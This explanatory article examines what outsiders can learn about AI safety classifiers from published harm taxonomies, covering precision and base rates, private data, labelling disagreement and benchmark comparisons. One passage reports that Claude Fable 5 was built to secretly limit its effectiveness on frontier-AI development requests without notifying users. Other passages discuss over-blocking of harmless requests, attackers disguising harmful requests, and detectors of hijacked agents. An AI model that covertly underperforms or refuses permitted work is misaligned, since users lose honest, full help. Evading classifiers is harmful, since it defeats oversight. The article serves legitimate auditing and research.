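# What outsiders can verify about a safety classifier from its published taxonomy

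## Safety classifiers, harm taxonomies and the data laboratories keep private

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores text or images for harm. Companies that run chatbots and other AI models place classifiers, usually smaller and cheaper models, around the main model. They use the scores to decide what to block, what to send to a different model and what to have a person review.

Developers usually publish a classifier's taxonomy, which is the list of harm categories it should catch, along with any definitions and examples. These lists are easy to collect. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares 174 categories from 17 sources (taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policy frameworks), nine of which are deployed systems. The classifier's training examples are much harder to obtain, as are many of the developer's test examples. Outsiders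 can therefore learn from the taxonomy what a classifier is meant to catch, but not how well it catches it.

### One request through a classifier

OpenAI offers a free classifier that other developers can call from their own applications, and it works in the usual way. The developer submits text or an image, and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. The classifier flags the content for a category if the score is above a threshold. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the input is a single frame from a war film. It scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags only violence. The guide does not give the thresholds. If they are simple cut-offs, a reader can infer only that the threshold for violence is no higher than 0.86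 and the one for graphic violence is no lower than 0.38.

A flag has no effect until someone decides what should follow from it. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, having it reviewed or acting against the account that sent it. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. That caution makes sense because a model's refusal to help with something harmful can itself be flagged for discussing the harm.

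A classifier can also trigger a fallback to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this approach for Claude Fable 5, which the company launched in 2026. When the biology classifier flags a request, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answers instead.

A list of harm categories does not determine where a classifier draws the line between allowed and blocked requests, because the developer chooses that separately. Anthropic leaves what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests that are very probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic explained that it can adjust the width of this margin and had made it wider than for earlier models.

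Developers also chain classifiers together. In one design from Anthropic, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only what it flags to a slower, more accurate one. The design can tolerate many false alarms from the first classifier because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Users see only the chain's final output.

### The taxonomy, the labelling guide and two sets of data

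Four kinds of material lie behind a safety classifier, and people often confuse them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an early account of OpenAI's moderation system, distinguishes taxonomy design from the labelling instructions and from the work of controlling data quality and finding rare examples.

| Material | What it contains | Do laboratories publish it? |
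|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Harm categories, often with a sentence or two on each | Usually |
| Labelling guide | The fuller rules for deciding which category an example belongs to | Sometimes, often only in part |
| Training data | The labelled examples from which the classifier learns | Seldom; a general description is more common |
| Test data | The labelled examples on which the developer measures errors | Public benchmarks yes, in-house sets seldom |

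*Paved with True Intents* (2026), an academic project, shows what a labelling guide adds. It prints the instructions to its annotators, who saw only the raw prompt, without earlier labels or each other's answers. They had to infer the user's intent from the text and grade the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers then collapsed the scale to two labels, so every prompt that an annotator had marked as uncertain received one of the two. The taxonomy, a separate document taken from an earlier project, includes none of these details.

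A language model can also do the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Pinterest gave a language model the written policy and checked its labels against a set that experts had labelled. Anthropic's equivalent of a labelling guide is a "constitution", a collection of written rules on allowed and disallowed content. To revise the Fable 5 biology classifier, the company rewrote the constitution, developed new training data from it and retrained the classifier on that data.

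The categories in a published taxonomy can have very different amounts of training data behind them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which documents a small classifier for attacks on AI models, lists fourteen harm categories, with 7,621 training examples for cybercrime and 31 for Nazi propaganda. A fifteenth category, with 2,948 examples, is missing from the breakdown but included in the totals. The fourteen listed categories together cover only 18.2% of the 192,464 unsafe examples. The developers disclosed these details, which outsiders could not have learned from the list of categories alone.

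The kinds of examples in the data also matter. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of HaloGuard, an openly released classifier, used their taxonomy to generate three kinds: harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts close to a particular boundary. Prompts of the third kind share the topic or vocabulary of a harmful request and differ only in intent. A classifier trained without them could learn to flag prompts by subject instead of intent.

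The available training data sometimes limit which categories a taxonomy includes. The seven-category classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) has no separate category for child sexual abuse or for weapons, because there was too little public training data on either to support one. A broad category on a published list may therefore reflect either a view about harm or just a shortage of examples.

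OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is a reasonable example of how laboratories currently report on test data. It publishes the full taxonomy and describes the training data in a paragraph. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on both public data and production data (data from real use), but it reports scores only for the public data.

### Recall, false positives, precision and the base rate

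Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of harmful items among all the items the classifier scores.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful: a base rate of 0.01%. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds respectable. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. A reviewer who opens the pile of 10,089 flags will find 90 harmful requests in it, so precision is about 0.9%. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general rule is:

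$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate, but its precision is 98.9%. Both precision figures are correct. An outsider who reads "99% precision" in a developer's document without knowing the make-up of the test set learns almost nothing about how the classifier performs in use.

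The base rate in the example is realistic for some harms. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% indicate suicidal thoughts or intent. It compares detecting such messages to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

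The example's 1% false-positive rate, however, is high by current standards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports a system that refused 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. At 0.05%, the false flags in the example drop from 9,999 to about 500. Precision rises to roughly 15%, but more than five flags in six are still false. When harm is rare, small changes in the false-positive rate have a large effect on precision, which is why Dobi and colleagues tuned their labelling model primarily to keep false positives down, subject to a floor on recall. They calculated that at a base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

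Precision also depends on which harmless cases are in the test set, so a test can overstate it even when the base rate is right. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines classifiers meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision would have been 11.7% if all the harmless cases had been ordinary ones, and 3.9% if all had been difficult.

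### Why the data stay private

The most obvious reason laboratories keep training data private is to protect users. Real conversations are valuable training material, and OpenAI includes de-identified real-world data in what it trains on. Publishing such conversations could expose the people who wrote them.

Even partners can have data they cannot share with each other. When Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' data. They tested the classifier on synthetic prompts instead (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, but in real traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations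 about news from the Middle East.

Anthropic's overall accuracy figure of 96.2% implies that only about a quarter of the test prompts were harmless, perhaps 80 in all. A test on 80 harmless prompts could produce no false positives even if the true false-positive rate were 3%. Synthetic data avoid the privacy problem, so a developer who keeps a purely synthetic data set private needs another reason for doing so.

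In the UK it is a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse images, including synthetic ones. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government acknowledged that this liability prevented developers from testing their models' safeguards. It proposed that ministers designate authorised testers, through an amendment to the bill that is now the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known abuse images to its general classifier and reserves a separate image classifier for approved organisations. Laboratories therefore cannot publish test sets of this material, and outside researchers cannot lawfully assemble their own.

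Publishing that data would also help attackers. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors already disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. Paired examples, one just allowed and the other just blocked, would show them how to do it better. This is a serious argument for withholding examples near the boundary, but a weaker one for withholding the rules in general, since Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity uses that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block.

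The last reason is commercial. Expert labelling is expensive, public data are thin for some harms, and a rival with a laboratory's labelled examples could skip much of the work. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, requires developers of the largest models to publish certain safety documents, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing and why. But these documents concern catastrophic risk, and the statute does not list a classifier's training or test data among their required contents.

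### Who wants to know, and what they can look at

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI) has complained that developers advertise safety based on internal testing that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate. Those who want to validate it have differing aims.

An auditor checks whether the classifier performs as its developer claims. A researcher wants to know how it behaves, where it fails and why. A regulator checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, which may include telling the truth. SB 53, for example, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Evidence that satisfies one may be of little use to another. A single harmful request that gets through is a finding for a researcher, but an auditor checking a claim of 90% recall expects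 some misses and needs a rate measured on a sample of known composition. The regulator may also need to know what the developer knew when it made the claim.

The evidence open to them runs roughly from what anyone can read to what a few people may see under supervision:

1. the text of the taxonomy;
2. controlled comparisons of classifiers that share a taxonomy or a test set;
3. the developer's own figures, in model cards (documents on one model or classifier) and system cards (documents on a whole product, with the classifier as one safeguard among several);
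4. the results of sending queries to a deployed classifier from outside;
5. reports from users about what the classifier blocked;
6. tests by people whom the laboratory has invited in, including red-teaming, in which they try to make a safeguard fail;
7. supervised access to the private data, by agreement or under legal compulsion.

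## What the text of a taxonomy shows by itself

A close reading of a taxonomy can establish a classifier's declared scope in some detail. Readers can easily confuse that scope with the classifier's actual behaviour, because people describe the two in almost the same words. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a summary of Anthropic's cybersecurity taxonomy for a trade news site, Mitchell (2026) wrote that one group of requests "is also blocked", although Anthropic had written only that it expects to block them.

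### OpenAI's thirteen moderation categories

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI restated the taxonomy of its free moderation classifier, briefly defining each of the thirteen categories and noting whether it covers images. Seven cover only text: harassment, hate and illicit advice, each with a second category for the threatening or violent form, and sexual content involving minors. The other six cover text and images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence, and three categories of self-harm content (promoting or depicting it, stating an intention to do it, and encouraging it or giving instructions).

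Someone who runs an image-sharing site can learn from the taxonomy that a racist cartoon is outside the declared scope of OpenAI's hate category, however good the classifier is, and that a slur written inside a picture presumably is too. The classifier might still flag the cartoon for violence if it depicts any.

The definitions also show which groups the hate category covers. It includes hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste, but not age or political opinion. OpenAI counts hateful content about any other group as harassment, and gives chess players as its example. A hateful attack on old people would therefore count as harassment, and a site that acts only on hate flags would probably miss it.

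Other definitions leave doubt about what they cover. The illicit category covers "advice or instruction" on illicit acts, yet OpenAI's example is the phrase "how to shoplift", which looks more like a request for advice than advice itself. The sexual category has an exception for sex education and wellness, but the violence category has none for news or fiction. It covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so on a literal reading it includes most war reporting. The labelling guide may settle such cases.

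The definitions also contain no error rates, so a reader cannot tell from the definition of hate whether the classifier catches nearly all hateful text or almost none. OpenAI's document does include performance figures, but those are measurements and must be checked separately.

### Anthropic's four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic's taxonomy for Claude Fable 5 also gives an intended response for each category. Much security work is "dual use", meaning both attackers and defenders do it, and the taxonomy sorts requests by how much they favour the attacker.

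| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
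| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, reverse engineering of malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic says that its examples describe "current intended behavior" and that the classifiers might change in response to feedback or lessons from real use. It also lists activities these classifiers do not cover, such as scams without malware, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. It does not say which are which, so a reader cannot tell from the list whether Fable 5 has any safeguard against wallet theft.

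Outsiders can use the text to dispute the policy. Anthropic says it prohibits some activities outright because they help attackers far more than defenders, but it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading detection. A security researcher who thinks those techniques belong under high-risk dual use can argue for that without seeing any training data.

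One boundary in the taxonomy depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, and is much more relaxed about the rest. When a rival model improves, the same request can move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one without any edit to the page. An outsider would need to know what other companies' models could do on a given day to work out even the declared scope for that day. The classifier would not change automatically, and Anthropic would presumably have to retrain or adjust it.

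### Ten claims and what the text does for each

Readers can use the text alone to settle claims about what the developer has declared. Claims about the classifier's output on a particular kind of input require testing, and the text gives the expected result to test against. The remaining claims depend on facts that the text does not cover.

| Claim | Effect of the text | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hate category does not extend to images | Settled | OpenAI marks the category as text only |
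| Age is not a protected characteristic in that category | Settled | OpenAI lists eight characteristics, without age |
| Anthropic means to block penetration testing on Fable 5, even by professionals | Settled | It gives this as its intention until it has better access controls |
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers are not there to catch scams without malware | Settled | Anthropic lists these scams as out of scope |
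| OpenAI's classifier flags abuse of chess players as harassment and not as hate | Testable | Anyone can submit such abuse and read the flags |
| Fable 5's classifiers block requests for ransomware | Testable | The expected result is a block |
| Fable 5 lets people debug ordinary code without interruption | Testable | The expected result is an answer |
| OpenAI's classifier misses fewer than a tenth of the hateful messages in real traffic | Untouched | The definitions contain no rates, and outsiders do not have the traffic |
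| The training data included enough examples of caste hatred | Untouched | Naming a group does not show how many examples there were |
| The published list includes every category that the classifier uses | Untouched | A developer can leave a category out |

The published taxonomy establishes that OpenAI declares its hate category to be text only. Finding out whether the classifier ever flags an image for hate requires testing it, which is easy because its output shows which type of input triggered each category.

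Testable claims are harder to refute than they look. If someone gets ransomware out of Fable 5, the safeguard has failed, but the taxonomy is not false, because Anthropic stated an intention there and not a success rate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. To refute the claim, a tester would need to send many requests and decide how many failures are too many, since the taxonomy sets no threshold. The tester can at least tell a classifier's block from a refusal by the model, because Anthropic promised in the same post to notify users of blocks.

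The debugging claim has a similar problem. Debugging was within the declared scope of what Fable 5 should allow. But only days before Mitchell reported on Anthropic's list, the company had announced that a retrained classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Both statements can be true, because the list allows for some false positives on benign work.

Outsiders can test very little of what the taxonomy says about low-risk dual use. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests and block a large fraction of them, so no single answer or block would be evidence against the description. Only an extreme result, such as a block on every request, would be hard to reconcile with it.

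The last claim in the table is plausible, since a category is missing from the breakdown in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Its developers acknowledged the gap, but others could omit a category without saying so. A classifier's operator may also have changed the taxonomy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for text and images with a default taxonomy of more than 80 specific risks, but anyone who deploys the classifier can substitute other rules. Someone examining a product built on SingGuard would need the operator's rules as well as the developer's.

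A category's presence in a taxonomy does not show that anyone has written tests for it. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) defined 13 hazard categories for an industry and academic consortium's safety test and wrote tests for seven. They disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the 13 definitions could not have told which seven had tests.

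### Comparing one company's list with another's

It is hard to notice what a taxonomy leaves out without comparing it with others. The most detailed comparison, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers went line by line through eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They chose not to use language models, and sorted every risk they found into 314 specific categories under 45 broader ones.

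Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, had a policy covering non-consensual nudity. No company's policy covered the disempowerment of workers, although a White House order had raised it. Companies often used the same heading but listed different things under it. Every company prohibited harassment, for example, which the researchers divided into 11 forms such as bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company's policy named more than six.

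Four developers (DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI) each covered more than 70% of the 45 broader categories. The researchers warned that this coverage does not measure how much a company does to reduce the risks. They also did not think more coverage was always better, because some risks that Chinese companies list, such as "subverting state power", reflect what the researchers regard as censorship.

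A newer comparison, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), has the same kind of limitation. It checked five companies' terms, collected in November 2025, against 15 broad categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. Only four categories appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety and abuse of the platform. But the researchers began with Anthropic's terms, because these were the most comprehensive, and took their categories from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies were therefore bound to do well, which makes the ranking weaker evidence than the individual gaps in each company's terms.

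Both studies compared rules for users rather than classifier taxonomies, and the two can differ. Davidson and colleagues found no specific prohibition of sexually explicit content in OpenAI's terms, yet OpenAI's moderation classifier has a category for it. They did find a prohibition on spreading misinformation, for which the classifier has no category. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes a similar distinction, telling users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a company's terms to determine what its classifier should catch.

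Comparing classifiers directly is also difficult because they can use the same word for different content. *Lost in Localization* (2025), a paper on building a multilingual safety test, matched the categories of 11 classifiers to its own list. It matched Microsoft Azure's "Hate" to both hate and insults, but OpenAI's "hate" to hate alone, because OpenAI puts insults under harassment. If Azure gives an insult a high hate score and OpenAI gives it a low one, both classifiers could be working as their developers intended. The matching is itself a judgement, in some cases based on a definition of only a few words.

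A shared standard would make taxonomies easier to compare. *SalamahBench* (2026), which presents a safety test for Arabic-language models, reports that several leading laboratories have used the MLCommons taxonomy as a reference point, but many organisations keep their own definitions. Some of this variety is deliberate. SingGuard has separate categories for politically sensitive content and animal abuse, and OpenAI's classifier has neither. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers describe their taxonomy as the policy of one deployment and call its categories for politics and religion normative, not technical. If a taxonomy lacks a category that another has, the developer may have overlooked the harm, may disagree that it is one, or may deal with it somewhere else. An outsider cannot tell which from the comparison alone, but can use it to decide what to ask.

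### Comparing versions of the same list

Changes to one company's taxonomy over time can be more revealing, since someone chose to edit the text, but the categories need to be counted the same way in each version. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), records five primary categories in OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper: sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI's current list has thirteen categories, including subcategories, which the 2022 taxonomy also had. Grouped in the same way, the current list has six primary categories, and the new one is illicit advice.

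Comparing versions of a policy can also show what a company has removed. AIR 2024 compared OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 usage policies and found that the newer one no longer had categories for depicting violence or for military uses and warfare. It had more detail on political manipulation. AIR 2024 suggests the removals might indicate a change of focus or of legal strategy, but the texts alone can't confirm either explanation.

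Companies' own summaries of their changes are not always complete. In August 2025 The Verge reported, in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, that Anthropic had added an explicit ban on developing biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. Anthropic's post about the changes had not highlighted the ban, which The Verge found by comparing the old and new policies. The old policy already banned weapons and dangerous materials designed to kill or injure, so the edit may have changed the emphasis more than the rule. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic similarly explains that new wording on surveillance and profiling "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

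Three successive copies of one Anthropic help article show both the value and the limits of comparing versions. The earliest, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, describes two blocked categories, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. Professionals could apply to have the second unblocked for their work, but never the first. By October 2026 the article had become Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, with three levels of access for approved users. According to this version, everyone else could still use the generally available models for several kinds of security work, including threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) and finding vulnerabilities in their own code.

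A later copy of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* drops both of those. Its equivalent sentence lists only reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting through security alerts. Anthropic could have quietly narrowed what ordinary users may do, or an editor could simply have shortened the sentence. The two texts don't show which, but the difference gives a tester a specific request to try. Both copies are dated October 2026, and the order is clear only because the second covers a newer model, so anyone tracking such pages should save their own dated copies.

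The October article also differs from the Fable 5 list, though probably without contradicting it. The list classes reverse engineering of malware as benign, whereas the article warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. The list describes what Anthropic intends for one model, and the warning describes what users may encounter across several. A reader who ignored this distinction could easily accuse the company of reversing its policy.

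### The case for publishing

A published taxonomy reveals little about a classifier's performance, and the main reason to publish one is that it puts the company on record. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, for example, Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its own effectiveness on them without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) was covering criticism of the model's restrictions the day after launch. Anthropic apologised, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and promised to make the safeguard visible by openly passing flagged requests to an older model.

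Users would have struggled to discover this safeguard themselves, because Anthropic had designed it to go unnoticed and a weak answer from a model can have many causes. The written disclosure gave critics something definite to object to, and their objection partly worked within days. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether, but Anthropic kept it.

Publishing definitions also reveals much less than publishing data. Vidgen and colleagues argued that hiding a safety test's questions while publishing clear definitions of each hazard gives developers a reason to make their models safer in general instead of preparing for known questions. They acknowledged that hidden questions can reduce trust in the test. Publishing the definitions and withholding the data would also suit classifiers.

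The more specific a company's text is, the more firmly outsiders can hold the company to it. Davidson and colleagues discuss Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people used from late December 2025 to make sexualised images of women and children. They cite a count of at least 20,000 images by early January. xAI's terms prohibited compromising child safety, so the researchers could point out that the images of children broke the company's own rules. They found no specific term to cite for the images of adult women.

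## Why very different classifiers can fit the same taxonomy

Even a detailed taxonomy leaves most of a classifier's behaviour undetermined, because the developer makes several decisions after writing it. The developer has people or models label examples using the definitions, chooses which examples to train on, picks a starting model and a training method, and sets the threshold for flagging a request. Each of these decisions affects which requests the classifier flags, and the developer can change any of them without changing the taxonomy.

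The taxonomy's text rules out some classifiers. For example, one that flagged cake recipes as hate speech would not fit OpenAI's definition. But many classifiers do fit, and some are much better than others. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes this point: "A taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary". The decision boundary is the line between what a classifier flags and what it lets through.

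### A worked example

Suppose two companies publish the same one-sentence definition of a category for advice on illicit acts. Some requests are overt, such as "how to shoplift". Others are indirect, such as a request for a story in which one character gives another usable, detailed instructions for shoplifting. Company A trained its classifier almost entirely on overt requests, and the classifier catches 95% of those but only 10% of the indirect ones. Company B trained its classifier on many requests of both kinds, and it catches 85% of overt requests and 80% of indirect ones.

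On a test set of 800 overt and 200 indirect requests, classifier A catches 760 of the overt requests and 20 of the indirect ones, or 78% overall. Classifier B catches 680 overt and 160 indirect requests, or 84% overall. These overall rates are similar, but the gap would widen if a larger share of the requests were indirect.

| Test set | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 overt, 200 indirect | 78% | 84% |
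| 200 overt, 800 indirect | 27% | 81% |

If *p* is the share of overt requests, the two recall figures are:

$$R_A = 0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p) \qquad R_B = 0.85\,p + 0.80\,(1-p)$$

Classifier A ranks first only when more than 87.5% of the requests are overt. Overt requests are the easiest to write, so a hastily assembled test set could well exceed that share and put A first, which is the wrong ranking for anyone worried about disguised requests.

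An outsider cannot tell A from B using their shared definition, because it does not distinguish overt from indirect requests. The example leaves out false positives. Classifier B may flag more harmless crime fiction, so some customers might reasonably prefer A.

Changing the threshold can have a similar effect within a single classifier. If indirect requests tend to get lower scores than overt ones, raising the threshold will make the classifier stop flagging the indirect ones first.

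### Labellers who disagree under one guide

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the security company Cisco writes its labelling guides. A category such as harassment typically begins as three separate documents. Outsiders see only the first, a two-paragraph public description. The other two are a workbook of rulings kept by the human reviewers and the instructions in the classification software. The three documents contradict each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment.

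To solve this, Cisco merged the three into a single guide for each category. The harassment guide is over 300 lines long. Four people then used the full guides to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Berlin and Swanda counted how often three of the four people were not unanimous about whether the user intended harm. These three disagreed on 30.1% of conversations for non-violent crime, 4.3% for harassment and 2.3% for hate speech. Three language models given the same guides disagreed less often, on 8.4%, 3.8% and 1.4%.

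Some of the human disagreement arose because annotators didn't follow the guide. They tended to file a conversation under one category, although several could apply. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target without working through the guide's decision rules. Non-violent crime was probably the hardest category because it covers everything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. Berlin and Swanda were arguing for labelling by language model, so they had some interest in human labellers doing badly. Still, many companies train classifiers on human labels, and a 30% rate of disagreement under a long and careful guide suggests that a one-sentence definition would leave even more to the labeller's judgment.

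Their test of short definitions better reflects the position of someone reading a public taxonomy. Six language models labelled conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the full guide. With the paragraph, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 cases, which is a high rate given how rare harmful content is. With the full guide, they disagreed in 1.5 of every 1,000.

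A published guide would therefore settle much more than a published paragraph. Berlin and Swanda withheld theirs because the guides describe harmful behaviour in detail and include adversarial examples. Even the full guides left 191 disagreements among the three strongest models. In most of the cases Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, the models cited different but real provisions of the guide. For example, a rule about slurs could conflict with an exception for education.

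Developers have to turn such disagreements into a single label before training. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety data set from the chipmaker NVIDIA, 12 annotators gave each item at least three labels and agreed about 74% of the time. The majority decided whether a conversation was safe. Annotators could also mark ambiguous items as "Needs Caution", and a developer can build a stricter classifier by counting those items as harmful, or a more lenient one by not counting them.

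The names of two earlier NVIDIA classifiers, Aegis Defensive and Aegis Permissive, suggest this choice. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on harmful content. Aegis Defensive caught 60.9% of the harmful content about finance, and Aegis Permissive caught 32.0%. For legal practice, the figures were 36.2% and 15.5%.

### Nineteen classifiers on one set of rules

POLY-GUARD is a test set built from real organisations' rules instead of its own taxonomy. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including social media, finance and law. For each rule, they had a language model with few safeguards write examples that broke it. They had each example rewritten into a harmless one on the same topic. They ran 19 classifiers on the set, which has over 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful.

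They scored the classifiers mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all 19 classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

Both figures are worse than they look, because a classifier that flagged every item in a half-harmful test set would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.667. The average classifier did barely better than that on hate speech and far worse on identity misrepresentation, mostly because the classifiers missed harmful content more often than they flagged harmless content. On social media as a whole, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479.

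The gap between the two categories is only partial evidence that a taxonomy does not determine how a classifier behaves, because the 19 classifiers have different taxonomies. Some may have no category for identity misrepresentation, so a low score on that category could reflect a missing definition, poor training or both. Language models wrote the examples, so scores on real posts could differ.

Classifiers from the same family make a fairer comparison, since they presumably share most of their categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3 comes in two sizes. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the smaller model's precision, calculated from F1 and recall, was close to 50% in every field, which is what random flagging would achieve on a test set where half the examples are harmful. The larger model's precision was about 80% on messaging platforms and 98% on cybersecurity. The smaller model still had the higher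 average F1, at 0.485 against 0.423, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that size does not guarantee better moderation. But the smaller model was doing little better than guessing, and a reader of Meta's category list would have had no reason to suspect it.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were not better at everything. Average F1 over 23 categories of Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in the first generation to 0.605 in the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth.

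### One policy, different training

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled experiment on image classifiers, because they keep the policy and the test images fixed and change only the training. They wrote five policies, from L1, which accepts every image, to L5, which prohibits even a picture of a kiss. They collected 62 pairs of images, each with a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful part. People then labelled every image under each policy, and 59% of the images were unacceptable under L5.

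The researchers trained each copy of a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a single policy and tested it on all five. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, except under L1, where no image is harmful and the score is accuracy.

| Training | Tested on L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| On L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
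| On L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

Every test included the text of the policy the model was supposed to apply. The models in the last column therefore received the same policy and the same images, yet their scores range from 0 to 84. The copy trained on L1 is an extreme case because it had learned to call everything safe, but even the copies trained on L4 and L5 differ by 26 points.

The original model flagged more than half of the images under L1, although that policy allows all of them. It evidently applied its existing standard of harm instead of the policy's.

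The test is small, and its results are not all consistent. The copy trained on L5 did almost as well under L4 as the copy trained on L4, scoring 73 against 74. The figures in the table come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, reduced the gaps. After reinforcement learning on L4 or L5, the copies scored within a point of each other under L5.

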